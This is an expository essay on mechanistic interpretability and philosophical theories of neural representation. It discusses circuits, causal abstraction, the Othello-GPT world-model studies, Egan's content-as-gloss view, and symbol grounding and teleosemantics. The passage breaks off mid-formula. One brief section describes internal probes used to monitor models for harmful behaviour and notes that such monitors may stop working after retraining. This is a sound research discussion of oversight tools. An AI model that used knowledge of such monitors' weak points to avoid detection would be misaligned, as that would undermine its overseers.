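A localiser is easier to interpret when its two conditions differ in only one respect, whereas sentences and strings of non-words differ in grammar, meaning and familiarity. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with closely matched ungrammatical ones for 67 features of English grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). In seven models, the units identified for a feature were consistent across different sentences that tested it, and those units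 contributed to the models' performance. Subject-verb agreement and other kinds of agreement shared many units.

### A test on a microprocessor

When researchers apply these methods to a brain, they have no known answer to check their results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, and treated starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour.

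"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped every game from starting in 1,560. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped only one or two of the games. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, which one game needed while starting up and another did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some of the 385 were specifically for running Donkey Kong.

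The other methods were no more successful. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. The researchers used a statistical method to summarise the activity of all the transistors with six signals. Some of the six closely followed either the chip's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The method had detected real features of the chip's activity, but it didn't reveal how the chip works. An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to change a stored number or send a result elsewhere.

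Jonas and Kording acknowledge that three games are a poor choice of behaviour, and that lesions might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A chip is also an unusual test case because nearly half of its transistors are indispensable, while brains and trained networks can usually lose individual cells or units with little effect. Grace Lindsay and David Bau, among others, argue that artificial neural networks are a better test bed because they learn to perform tasks such as recognising objects and spread the work over many units, as brains do.

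The drawback is that nobody knows how a trained network works either. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) considers the objection that without a known answer, researchers can't tell whether a method has succeeded. One solution is to test methods on networks built to work in a known way. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a program that converts a short human-written algorithm into the weights of a transformer. But a method that works on such a network may not work on one that has learned its own solution. The 2022 paper warns that researchers who test only on simple, well-understood cases may develop methods that find the kind of explanation those researchers already expect.

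### Features and circuits

If single units respond to several unrelated things, researchers need another way to divide up a network. Many now assume that a network represents each feature of its input, such as "baseball" or "plural", as a particular combination of units, called a direction in its activity. A network can represent more features than it has units if the directions interfere only slightly and few features are present at once.

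A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for these directions. It tries to rebuild each pattern of activity by adding up a few directions from a long list:

activity ≈ 2.1 × (direction 40) + 0.7 × (direction 913)

Training adjusts the list of directions so that a few of them add up to something close to the original activity. A researcher then looks at which texts activate direction 40 and gives it a label such as "baseball".

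The results depend on the experimenter's choices. With a longer list of features, a single feature such as "dog" might split into several, such as "poodle" and "terrier". Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different individual features, even when the features as a group cover much the same range of activity.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a problem only if you expect a network to have one true decomposition. A biologist can explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and the best choice depends on the question. The paper suggests judging a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The categories "dog" and "poodle" are compatible in this way. But if two decompositions predict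 different results from the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, and a pluralist still has to find out which.

A circuit shows how components work together. Hanna and colleagues treat a model as a graph, in which attention heads and feed-forward blocks are joined by connections called edges, and look for the smallest set of edges that can do a task. To test a circuit for "The keys on the cabinet", they keep the activity that passes through the circuit and replace everything else with activity from "The key on the cabinet". They measure the circuit's faithfulness as:

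faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

If the full model scores 0.8, the model running entirely on the altered sentence scores −0.6, and the circuit scores 0.6, faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or 0.86. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers have to ablate the circuit itself.

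The researchers used circuits to look for a language network again. They chose five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five that required reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. For each task in each of five models, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the largest circuit contained only about 3%.

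If models had a unified language network, circuits for the five language tasks should share many edges. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 20 in common, have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 between language tasks, 0.11 between the other tasks, and 0.11 between a language task and one of the others. Nearly all the overlaps were larger than expected by chance, but they don't suggest a single network for language.

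However, when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, language circuits did better on language tasks than on non-language tasks. Two circuits that share only a few edges could still do each other's tasks if those edges account for most of each circuit's performance. Whether the models have something like a language network therefore depends on whether researchers compare the circuits' parts or what the circuits can do.

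Finding the smallest circuit may also be impossible in practice. A model with only 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, far too many to check. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the problem are computationally intractable even for simple networks, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest problems that are tractable, such as finding a circuit with at least one component whose removal would break it.

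Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Hanna and colleagues estimate every edge's importance from a few runs of the model instead of testing each edge separately, then keep the highest-ranked edges. A circuit found this way may reproduce the behaviour but not be the smallest or only circuit that does. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

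### When a network runs an algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behavior, but not what procedure they carry out. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use Marr's levels to separate these two questions in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. Finding units that encode whether a subject is plural is a result about implementation. Saying that a network first finds the subject, then identifies its number, then chooses the verb is a claim about its algorithm.

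Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a network runs an algorithm if its states correspond to the algorithm's variables and changing a state always has the effect that changing the matching variable would have. They call this relation causal abstraction.

They illustrate it with a task on four binary digits. The algorithm checks whether the first two digits match and whether the last two match, then answers yes if both checks give the same result. An algorithm that counts the 1s and checks whether the total is even would give the same answers, so correct answers can't show which of the two a network runs.

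Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one pair of units is equal only when the first two digits match, and another pair does the same for the last two. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 0010, but gives the first pair of units the values they have for 0111. If the network runs the matching algorithm, the result should be:

| Input | First two match? | Last two match? | Answer |
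|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | Yes | No | No |
| 0111 | No | Yes | No |
| 0010, with the first pair of units from 0111 | No | No | Yes |

The network should answer yes, although the correct answer for each original input is no. There would be no reason to expect this if the network simply counted the 1s in one step. If every such swap has the predicted effect, the experimenter has good evidence that the network runs the matching algorithm.

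How strict the test is depends on how freely researchers may match a network's states to an algorithm's variables. Philosophers noticed decades ago that with a sufficiently contrived mapping, almost any physical object could count as running almost any program. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, even a language model with random weights can pass the test for an algorithm that solves a task the model can't do, because the mapping itself does the computation. Requiring a simple mapping, such as one direction in the activity for each variable, avoids this but may exclude networks that represent a variable in a more complicated way.

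Even a perfect causal abstraction covers only the inputs that researchers have tested. Researchers must also think of an algorithm before they can test for it, and networks may use unfamiliar ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person might add the numbers and then subtract 12, but the transformer had learned a method based on waves of different frequencies, which researchers understood only after reverse-engineering the network.

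### Explanation and monitoring

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers now have many ways to observe a network but no agreed way to infer mechanisms from what they observe. They want researchers to treat the choice to examine units, features or circuits as a hypothesis, to test how far each result depends on the method of measurement, and to check what stays the same when conditions change. In some language models, for example, the algorithm for a task remained similar during training while the components that carried it out changed, so an explanation in terms of particular components would have become outdated before training ended.

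They point out that neuroscientists learned these lessons slowly, moving from studying cells that seemed to recognise faces to studying patterns across whole populations of cells, and that research on image networks then repeated much of this history. But their principles set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and following all of them in a study of a large model would be very expensive.

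In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on practical problems in AI safety. The team planned to measure its progress on test tasks and to try simple methods before complicated ones.

Monitoring a model for signs of harmful behaviour is one such problem, and a monitor doesn't have to meet the standards for a mechanistic explanation. A probe that reliably gives a warning before a model writes harmful code is useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. But the correlation behind the warning may disappear when developers retrain the model or people use it in new ways, and developers who don't know the mechanism will find it hard to predict when this will happen.

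## When an internal state counts as a representation

A monitor can rely on information that the network itself never uses, but explaining a network's behaviour by how it represented its input requires more than the presence of such information. Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activity inside a network a representation, whatever the network does with it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, regard this as an engineering sense of the word, useful for describing how networks encode and compress data. Cognitive scientists usually use the word more strictly. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to produce appropriate behaviour by encoding information about something outside the system.

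Retinal cells respond to light, but also to pressure, which is why people see flashes when they press on their closed eyes. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept* that scientists still say these cells represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light has a role in vision.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the stricter meaning into tests that researchers can run on a network. Suppose BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to work, some pattern of activity in BERT has to meet three criteria:

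| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about words' parts of speech | A probe can read the part of speech from the activity for new sentences |
| Use | BERT uses this information to judge sentences | Reducing the information makes the judgements worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | The activity can be wrong about a word | Correcting the activity for "waltzes" makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence |

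The words "in the expected way" matter because almost any damage makes a network worse. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If an experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should each get about 50%. If the model switches to "was", the experimenter has disturbed something else. Harding therefore also requires that the intervention leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, which researchers can check with more probes.

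Patching is a poor test of misrepresentation. It shows what BERT would do with the internal activity produced by another sentence, and the experimenter has to assume that this activity represents that other sentence correctly. To explain an error as misrepresentation, the experimenter needs to know what BERT would do if it correctly represented the sentence it got wrong.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition, and applies them to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation explains nothing on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant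 for its purposes. But the explanation of BERT's mistake depends on that criterion. If BERT's activity carried no information about parts of speech, BERT would not be misrepresenting "waltzes", and the researcher would need a different explanation.

### A network that learned a board game from lists of moves

The best-known test case is a network trained on the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

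Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and the training data contained no rules or pictures of the board. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another copy, trained without games that began with one particular opening move, had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had not seen, so the network had not simply memorised games.

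The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights, misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, little better than probes of an untrained network. A slightly more powerful, nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe in an untrained network. This result meets the information criterion.

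To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions scored against the edited boards. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have relied on memorised games. It averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions.

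The researchers edited a middle layer and then repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers still had access to activity from earlier moves and could otherwise restore the disc's original colour.

These results are good evidence that the network uses the information. Harding tests for use by reducing the information and checking whether performance gets worse, whereas Li and colleagues replaced the information and correctly predicted which new moves the network would choose. If the edits had also scrambled the network's information about the other squares, its moves would not have matched the edited boards so closely.

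### What later research revised

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a remaining worry that the nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board from information about the moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered it by training linear probes to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% with the black and white labels to 99.6% with the new ones.

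The labels matter so much because the players alternate. A pattern of activity that means "mine" corresponds to a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. A linear probe for black discs would have to reverse its reading every turn, which it can't do with fixed weights. The worry was therefore partly justified. The nonlinear probe was probably converting ownership into colour, but it did not have to reconstruct the whole board.

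Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's internal board by adding a single direction to its activity at each layer. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position after they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 after they erased a disc, compared with a baseline of about 2.7 in both cases.

Even an accuracy of 99% can be misleading if a much simpler method does almost as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe's score with a floor, which is the best score obtainable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best obtainable from the full input:

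share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Nanda and colleagues found that a simple baseline, guessing each square's most common state at that point in an Othello game, is right 61.8% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 99.6% of the time, so it achieved (99.6 − 61.8) / (100 − 61.8), or 99%, of the possible improvement over this baseline. A method that also used the list of moves but ignored captures would probably set a higher baseline. There is also evidence from other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

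How the network uses its internal board is less clear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating this board and then working out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete internal board did. As the game board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network combines these rules with that board. Further reverse-engineering suggests that it computes the internal board with many separate rules, each covering a small area.

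The result also depends on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. When two openings led to the same board, this network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. Experts who reach the same position in different ways may play differently from there, which could explain some of the inconsistency, but not the invalid games.

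In other networks, the decoded board may have little to do with the predicted moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared the changes in activity that would most affect a board probe with those that would most affect the next move. The two directions of change were almost at right angles, so a small change along the probe's direction would hardly affect the move, and vice versa. Training a network to make its board easier to decode barely improved its moves. Such a network meets the information criterion, but the evidence that it meets the use criterion is weak.

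### When the board is wrong

Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on E4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on C4. Black can legally play on C4 only because the move traps the white disc. Suppose also that Othello-GPT gives C4 almost no probability, and a probe reads the disc on D4 as "mine" when it is "yours". If an experimenter changes the activity for D4 to "yours" and the probability of C4 rises, the network had misrepresented the disc. If the probability stays the same, the mistake came from somewhere else.

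The network makes real mistakes that can be tested this way. Cao and colleagues found that its probability of producing an illegal move grows during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The editing experiments already show that misrepresentation is possible in principle, which is all that Harding's criterion requires. After an edit, the activity didn't match the game being played, and the network predicted moves that suited the edited board instead. But the experimenters caused these errors, so the results don't show how often the network makes such errors by itself.

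Correlation alone can't explain any of these cases. Suppose the "mine" pattern for D4 occurs whenever the disc there is the player's own, and also after one confusing sequence of captures that leaves it with the opponent. The pattern then correlates perfectly with the condition "the disc is mine, or it is the opponent's after that sequence". If a state represents whatever it correlates with, the pattern is correct even after that sequence, and the network can't be wrong about the disc.

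The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem in 1987. If a horse seen in poor light causes the same brain activity as a dog, we want to say that the brain has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the activity correlates with both, so correlation gives no reason to count the horse as an error. Landau and Keren add that the activity also correlates with everything on the way from the dog to the brain, such as the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. They argue that similarity scores have the same limitation.

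*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches left for objects on her right. Her visual system still carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, because each position produces a different pattern. Measuring that information would not reveal that she was misrepresenting anything.

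*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing something just meant carrying this kind of information, no representation could be false. Other notions of information are less strict.

Harding avoids the problem by considering how the rest of the network uses a state. When the state for D4 indicates "mine", later layers treat the disc as the player's own, which is an error because the task is to predict legal moves. But the researcher chose both the task and the property to test. Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the network represents if they always occur together and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Geiger and colleagues raise a similar concern about algorithms.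 What a state represents depends partly on its role in the algorithm the system runs, so loose standards for matching networks to algorithms would also permit too many claims about representation. Theories of content try to find a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the researcher's choices.

### Does content explain anything?

Researchers who had traced every step from Othello-GPT's input to its output might still say that some of the activity represents a board, but it isn't obvious what this would add. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that it would add nothing to the explanation itself. Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument and replies to it in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*.

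For Egan, a complete explanation of a cognitive ability covers the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the features of the environment that its internal states reliably vary with. Content is a "gloss" that scientists add to help readers see how the computation relates to the ability. For example, brain activity that varies with faces also varies with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, scientists say that it represents faces because that description helps their readers most.

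Egan sets two conditions that content would have to meet to be part of the explanation. It would have to be essential, so that changing it would change the system itself, and it would have to depend on a natural relation between the state and the world, not on what scientists find convenient.

A cash register seems to fail the first condition. If a shopkeeper uses it to add weights instead of prices, the numbers on its display stand for something different, but the machine works exactly as before. Othello-GPT seems to fail too. Its tokens are just 60 numbers, and training on the same sequences would have produced the same network if they had recorded some other process with the same structure.

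Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that some neuroscience meets them. The main example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 research on how the brain recognises faces. Heemskerk argues that their theory classifies brain states by what they represent, so a change in content would affect either how well the system recognises faces or how it does so. What the system can tell apart, and what later stages can decode, also limit the content that scientists can reasonably assign. For instance, if the system distinguishes two people whose eyes and mouths are arranged alike, the description "two dots above a curved line" leaves out something the system registers. Heemskerk expects content to be only a gloss in research that doesn't meet the conditions.

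The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Egan's explanation already includes reliable relations between internal states and the environment. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", they could read and edit the board with simple linear methods. A defender of content could say that they had discovered what the activity really represented, and Egan could reply that they had found a better description of what it varied with. Errors are harder to explain on Egan's view, because a description of what a state varies with doesn't imply that any of its values is a mistake. Calling a value a mistake requires a standard of success, which Egan takes from the task that scientists set out to explain.

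In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond first asks what the notion of representation helps scientists do. Richmond thinks philosophers have approached the subject in the wrong order. They usually assume that explanations in terms of representation work by attributing a special property to part of the brain, and then argue about what that property is.

Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach could treat its electrical pulses as standing for 1s and 0s and its circuits as performing logical operations, then use logic to predict what the computer will do and work out which parts to examine. Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. They describe a pin that slides in a slot in terms of the moon's uneven motion across the sky. Richmond argues that this description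 helps them understand the device whether or not it represents the moon in any philosophically rigorous sense.

Richmond's account fits the Othello research well. By treating patterns of activity as squares on a board, researchers could use the rules of the game as a model of the network and predict which moves it would choose after they edited its activity. The account explains why talk of representation is useful even if Egan is right about content, but it is less helpful with errors. If the computer on the beach outputs a 0 where your model predicts a 1, you might have misunderstood the circuit, or the circuit might be faulty. To tell which, you need some idea of what the circuit is supposed to do.

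### What different fields mean by the word

Researchers mean different things by "representation", perhaps because they use the notion for different purposes. Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describe three levels at which people use the word.

At the first level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. This definition is common in machine learning, and it lets researchers study the mathematical properties of a network's activity without settling what counts as a "real" representation. It is also very permissive, since by this definition your heart rate represents how excited you are.

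At the second level, the information also has to be useful for the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use. Information can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which objects are in view, but an animal's brain has to process them a great deal before it can use that information. A rat in a maze might have easily decodable information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food, although the information could become useful if the rat tried to climb out. Researchers who use linear probes often work at this level, because they assume that other parts of the system can use information in a linear format.

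At the third level, the system has to use the information. This is closest to Harding's criteria and to what many philosophers mean by representation. Research on Othello-GPT covers all three levels. The nonlinear probe showed that the information was present, the linear probe showed that it was in a usable format, and the edits showed that the network used it.

According to Baker and colleagues, each level suits different research, so none is more correct than the others. Confusion arises when evidence from one level seems to support a claim at another. For example, a neuroscientist may show only that some activity correlates with a stimulus, then call the activity a representation in a way that implies other brain areas use it.

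Critics have proposed defining "representation" more precisely or abandoning the term. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that neuroscientists can't define it precisely yet, because they don't know what a successful explanation of perception or memory will look like, or whether it will involve single cells, whole networks or something else. They think more experiments will clarify the concept better than philosophical analysis alone. This defence is less convincing for vague claims about a network whose weights are available, because researchers can often test whether the network uses the information they have decoded.

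## Where the content of a network's states could come from

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that a language model uses whenever it answers questions about uranium, and they call it a representation of uranium. The pattern may seem to be about uranium only because the researchers know what the word means. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's internal states could be about things in the world without depending on anyone's interpretation, which he called the symbol grounding problem.

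### From symbols to vectors

Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar characters, a search he compared to a merry-go-round. A learner could memorise which characters define which others and still not know that one of them means "horse".

Symbolic AI programs followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed instructions to move simulated blocks, but the word "block" was connected to those blocks only because Winograd had programmed the connection. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, which he expected neural networks to supply.

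Many language models have learned only from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that these models face a new version of Harnad's problem. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols. The vector for "horse" is close to the vector for "pony" because people use the two words in similar contexts. But this relation between the vectors doesn't connect either of them to a horse. A photocopier doesn't raise the problem, because the person who wrote the original page meant something by it, whereas a language model mostly writes sentences that nobody has written before.

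Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. It has never seen anything on the islands. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has had access only to the form.

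Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Because language models now give plausible answers to such questions, Coelho Mollo and Millière revise the story so that the castaways may never notice that the octopus is answering them. Still, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is wrong about at least some language models.

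### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use in at least five ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them by what each connects:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the feel of kicking |
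| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding and another's | Two people checking that they mean the same street |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | A medical program looking up a symptom in its database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" treats referential grounding as basic because the other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. If "football" gets its meaning from a mental image of a football, something still has to make that image about footballs. The same is true of a database entry or a meaning that two speakers agree on. Words like "and" and "or" are exceptions, since their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow, which a model could learn from text alone.

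In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but argues that the problem of grounding vectors this way remains unsolved.

### Two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their requirements from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents in terms of its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function, even though nobody designed it.

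To be referentially grounded, a state has to meet two conditions:

1. **A causal-informational relation.** The state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system uses that information.
2. **A selection history.** The state persisted through evolution, learning or training because carrying this information helped the system.

The second condition is meant to explain error. Smoke from a machine at a concert is not a mistake about fire, because the smoke was never supposed to indicate anything.

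The standard example comes from 1959, when Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark objects moving nearby. A passing fly makes the cells fire, and the frog snaps at it, so the cells meet the first condition. They meet the second because frogs with such cells caught more food and left more offspring. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the cells fire and the frog snaps again. The cells' activity correlates with pellets as well as flies, but catching pellets never helped a frog to survive. Teleosemantics therefore counts the response to the pellet as an error, which is its answer to Fodor's disjunction problem.

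Philosophers who accept this account still disagree about what the cells represent. Ruth Millikan argues that they represent food, because the rest of the animal needs the signal to find food. Karen Neander focuses on what the cells can respond to, and concludes that they represent a small, dark, moving thing. On her view, the frog's visual system is right about the pellet, even though the pellet doesn't feed the frog. Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea extend the approach to learning within one lifetime. For Shea, feedback can give a system a task much as natural selection does, by making successful behaviour more likely to continue.

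A language model can meet the first condition only indirectly. Physicists measure uranium and write about it, other people write about what the physicists wrote, and developers train a model on the resulting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people can talk about enriched uranium even though most of them have never been near any. Text also shares some of the world's structure, since writers tend to describe events in the order they happened. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* adds that informational theories of content allow many kinds of causal route, so the octopus's isolation from the islands doesn't by itself prevent it from representing coconuts.

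Someone who learns about uranium from a book already understands words like "metal" and "heavy", partly from handling heavy metal things, which a language model has never done. In their 2026 summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference. They don't think it disqualifies the model, because what someone means can depend on other people without being merely those people's interpretation.

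### What training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet. A pretrained model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends on whether its predictions match the text, regardless of what the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for further functions that a model acquires through predicting tokens.

Their main argument concerns post-training. Developers can show judges pairs of answers and ask which one is more accurate. A training method then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. This gives more influence to internal states that lead to accurate answers. The accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium, so the states that lead to accurate answers about it acquire the function of carrying information about uranium. A state can have this function without always performing it successfully.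 An animal's predator detector may raise many false alarms, because fleeing from nothing is less harmful than being eaten, but it still represents predators. In the same way, a model that sometimes makes things up can have states that represent the world.

A second, more tentative argument is that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a network's states content. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. With 200 countries and 50 ways of asking for a capital, a model could memorise 10,000 questions and answers, or it could learn 200 capitals and 50 phrasings. The second requires learning far less, so training should favour states that track whatever lies behind the different wordings. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this mainly in domains with strict rules, and their chief example is Othello-GPT's internal board.

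They also suggest that examples in a prompt could set a temporary standard. In a 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 colour names paired with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, then asked it for the amounts for a new name. Whether its answer is right depends on the colour itself. Any function acquired this way would disappear with the prompt, and this has no obvious parallel in animals.

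The argument about economy is convincing for Othello because the moves determine the state of the board. It is weaker for capitals because the different wordings could reflect either which city is the capital or which city people believe is the capital.

### Text or world

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, develops this worry for theories that base content on shared structure. The best-known biological example of shared structure is the rat's place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so relations among the cells mirror relations among the places. On some accounts of how rats plan, the brain uses this internal map to find a short route to a goal.

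Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models, such as those between internal distances and the similarity of colours, or between a direction in the activity and the order of historical events. But structures are easy to match, and distances in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that later processing responds to the internal relations and the system's success depends on how well those relations match the world.

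Some models seem to pass the first test. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of Poland added a particular vector to its activity, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the model shifted towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism, but the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector evidently affects the output.

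The second test depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Like the frog's cells, the model has two plausible standards of success that usually agree. Williams uses the training history to choose between them. Pretraining reinforces probable text, whether or not it is true, while the people who rate answers in post-training judge their content. If the correspondence explains the model's success by the standard set in post-training, the model could represent the world.

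### A popular misconception

Text and world already come apart wherever many people believe something false. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but studies of habitual knuckle-crackers have found no such link. Suppose that 70% of the texts that raise the question answer yes and 30% answer no. If a pretrained model can't tell which kind of text it is reading, its average loss is:

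loss = −0.7 × ln P(yes) − 0.3 × ln P(no)

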